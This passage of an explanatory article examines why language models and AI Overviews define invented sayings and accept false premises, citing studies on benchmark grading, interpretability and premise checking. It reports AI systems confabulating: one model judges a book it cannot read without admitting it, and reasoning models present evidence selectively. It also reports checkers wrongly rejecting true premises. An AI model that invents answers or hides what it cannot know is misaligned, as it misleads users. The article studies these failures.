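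The gap was much wider for some models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.83% of a sample of invented terms when asked whether they existed, and 35% when asked what they meant. It often defined terms that it would have rejected if asked whether they existed. For invented names of things like festivals and battles, however, the wording made almost no difference, and the model accepted about 29% either way.

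The false premise can't fully explain why models accept made-up terms. "When did this term originate?" and "What does it mean?" both assume that the term exists, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.26% of the terms when asked about a date. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date question allows fewer plausible answers than a question about meaning. This fits the made-up sayings well, since almost any sentence about an animal can be read as advice.

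They also noticed that web search often helps chatbots decline to define an invented term, probably because the search finds nothing. AI Overviews used a search engine in April 2025 but still defined the sayings. An empty result helps only if the system treats it as evidence that the phrase may be invented.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from a large collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only this stage will make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors. An invented saying gives the model even less to learn from, because it doesn't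 appear in the text at all.

In the second stage, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and less prone to such errors. They judge their progress partly by tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, guessing earns a higher score on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know".

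Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 20% confident would average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points by answering, so it should abstain and score zero. Under the usual grading, the same guess would have an expected score of +0.2.

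The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what the tests reward, not how much of a model's behaviour comes from being tuned to do well on them. The argument also fits invented sayings imperfectly, because it concerns questions that have a right answer. If a test included the badger saying, the right answer would be to reject the premise, and a fair grader would give that a point. An indirect link is more plausible. A model tuned on thousands of answerable questions gets little practice at finding fault with a question.

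Telling a language model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction when they asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### A false sense of familiarity

The third explanation comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found a circuit (a set of connected internal signals) that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a competing signal for "known entities", which suppresses the default reply and lets the model answer. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate that signal, so the model declines to say which sport he plays.

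The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" signal while asking about Batkin, and the model quite consistently replied that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the signal changed the answer. The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. In one case, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

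An invented proverb might cause a similar misfire. The badger saying uses common words and is phrased like a proverb, so the model could treat it as familiar without having any record of its use. This is an analogy, because the experiments tested Claude on people's names, while Google uses Gemini. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

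### Two hundred invented Persian sayings

The closest large test to the badger search is in Persian. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) mainly examines whether models can tell real idioms and proverbs from convincing fakes. It includes 200 fakes of four kinds. Some change one word of a real saying, so that the sun, instead of the moon, "won't stay behind the clouds". Others reverse a saying's meaning, copy the structure of proverbs without borrowing their words, or draw on Persian culture and history. Native speakers checked that none of the 200 was in use.

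The researchers asked six models two questions about each fake: whether it was fake and whether it was real. The table shows how often each model accepted the fakes as real, with the questions labelled as in the paper's main text.

| Model | "Is it fake?" | "Is it real?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 20.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 21.0% |
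| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 33.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 61.75% |
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 83.25% |

The wording made a large difference, but the direction is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix label the two questions in opposite ways. If the main text is right, DeepSeek-V3 usually answered "no" both when asked whether the sayings were fake and when asked whether they were real. If the appendix is right, it usually answered "yes" to both, agreeing with whatever the question suggested. Only the second pattern resembles what happened with the badger. The averages are the same either way.

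Both questions also openly raise the possibility that the saying is fake, which a search for its meaning doesn't do. Based on Jung and Gonen's results, the models would probably have accepted more of the fakes if they had been asked what the sayings meant.

The models were generally better at detecting fake sayings that differed from a real one by a single word than fakes that only copied a proverb's structure. If familiar wording were the main reason models accept fakes, the one-word changes should have been among the hardest to detect. The results therefore give only mixed support to that explanation.

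A low rate in the table doesn't necessarily mean a model knows Persian sayings well. This part of the test contained no real sayings, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Qwen3-235B rejected most of the fakes, but when another part of the study asked for Persian equivalents of English idioms, 94% of its answers were literal translations or inventions.

### Newer models

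The models in the Persian test date from 2025. Some later models are much better at spotting a bad question, although most of the evidence doesn't involve sayings. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly rejected 20% of them. The figure was 48% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, but only 37% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

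Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. By that standard, the overviews of April 2025 were typical of their time. The later differences between developers' models suggest that training choices matter a great deal. This fits the second explanation but doesn't show that test grading was the cause.

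The scores are a limited guide to how models handle invented sayings. Three models graded the answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, and they agreed only about 80% of the time. An answer also counted as a clear rejection only if the model declined to engage with the question, so one that called a saying unfamiliar and then offered a possible meaning, as a good overview would, might count as only partial recognition.

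Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots* asked three chatbots to define "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". ChatGPT described it as a saying popular with Gen Z. Claude said it was not an established expression and refused to make up a definition. Gemini also said it wasn't a standard idiom, but pointed out its resemblance to having an ace up one's sleeve and suggested the speaker was joking about being ready to eat. The article preferred Claude's answer, but Gemini's was just as honest and more informative. The test used one phrase, and the article doesn't identify the model versions.

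Newer models can still accept a premise they can't check. *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a headmaster's cricketing abilities as portrayed in a 1977 biography, which the post's author believed had never been digitized. The model called the biographer's assessment "slightly generous" and never said that it couldn't read the book. When the author repeated the question at several reasoning levels and asked for "epistemic humility", only one version said that it couldn't.

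### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. In principle, this gives them a chance to notice a false premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests that assumed it with increasing force, from a neutral question to a demand for an article citing evidence for it. Six models answered the requests with reasoning off or at a minimum, and again with more reasoning.

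Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the request was most forceful. They also gave fewer neutral answers, which is a drawback when the evidence is mixed. It would also be a drawback for an unfamiliar saying, since the right answer is often that nobody can tell.

The researchers read 240 cases in which a reasoning model had supported a false claim. The model often used its intermediate steps to build a case for the claim. It expressed uncertainty in these steps in 57% of the cases, and it presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts in 43%.

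Most of these claims were about subjects with plenty of evidence. Reasoning seems to help even less with invented terms. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 55% when asked what they meant. More reasoning reduced the second figure only to 41%.

### False premises in live searches

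All these tests put questions directly to models, but an AI Overview also depends on Google's search results and filters. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam describe how they studied the whole system by collecting Google results for a week in January 2026. Some of their searches were neutral, while others used the language of people who believe that aircraft trails are secret weather control, or that "15-minute cities", a planning idea about keeping services close to home, are a plot to control residents.

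The overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theories, though they often did little more than call them misinformation. But 12.5% of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Loaded wording in a search changed the answers, particularly when the search mentioned a lesser-known claim. The overviews did better on the conspiracy theory about aircraft trails, which is older and which Google had already taken steps against in its ordinary results.

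This supports the first explanation under real conditions, because a search for "15 minute city segregation" contains an assumption, much as the badger search did. It also suggests that the problem is worse where fewer sources contradict the assumption. The 12.5% figure covers only one topic, so it doesn't measure how often overviews accept false premises in general. Google replied that the vast majority of overviews are accurate, and that they are meant to match web content "to the words in your query". Matching those words closely may be part of the problem when the query contains the mistake.

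### Doubting real sayings

Software could check every premise before it answers, but it may then reject some true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several methods of catching false premises on four sets of questions. The methods that caught more false premises also tended to reject more true ones.

The fact-checking step was the weak point. With web search on, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of the false premises in one set of simple factual questions, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of the true premises. The models tended to treat a premise they couldn't confirm as false.

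How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues found a false premise in about 13 of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots. When they weighted their results to match that share, answering directly without any special check worked best.

Made-up sayings are probably a small share of searches about sayings, so a checker that flags them could give mostly false warnings. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 100 out of 10,000 such searches are for fakes. A checker that catches 90 of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 real sayings would issue 585 warnings, of which 495, or about 85%, would be wrong. For at least half the warnings to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 90 real sayings, or about 0.9%.

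Rare real sayings are the most at risk. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more on invented terms and names also tended to abstain more on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.755. For common ones, the correlation was 0.322. The models that were best at rejecting inventions also tended to abstain more on real terms and names, so some of their apparent skill may have been general caution.

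"Had the radish" is a real Vermont expression, although the comic-strip character Jeremy made it up for himself. Zwicky (2024), in *This idiom has had the radish*, found it in neither the Dictionary of American Regional English nor Green's Dictionary of Slang. A checker that relied on those two works, or on the comic strip, would have wrongly concluded that the saying was fake.

In 2017, the Vermont weekly *Seven Days* answered a reader's question about the saying "had the radish". The proverb scholar Mieder gave the example "That old tractor's finally had the radish." He had learned the saying from his wife, who heard it at the high school where she taught. A search that found this article could have confirmed that the saying existed, but not where it came from. Readers of a website about word histories had suggested a scene in *Gone With the Wind*, a German expression about seeing radishes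 from below, and wild radishes that poison sheep. After checking his reference library, Mieder would say only that the phrase might have arisen in Vermont.
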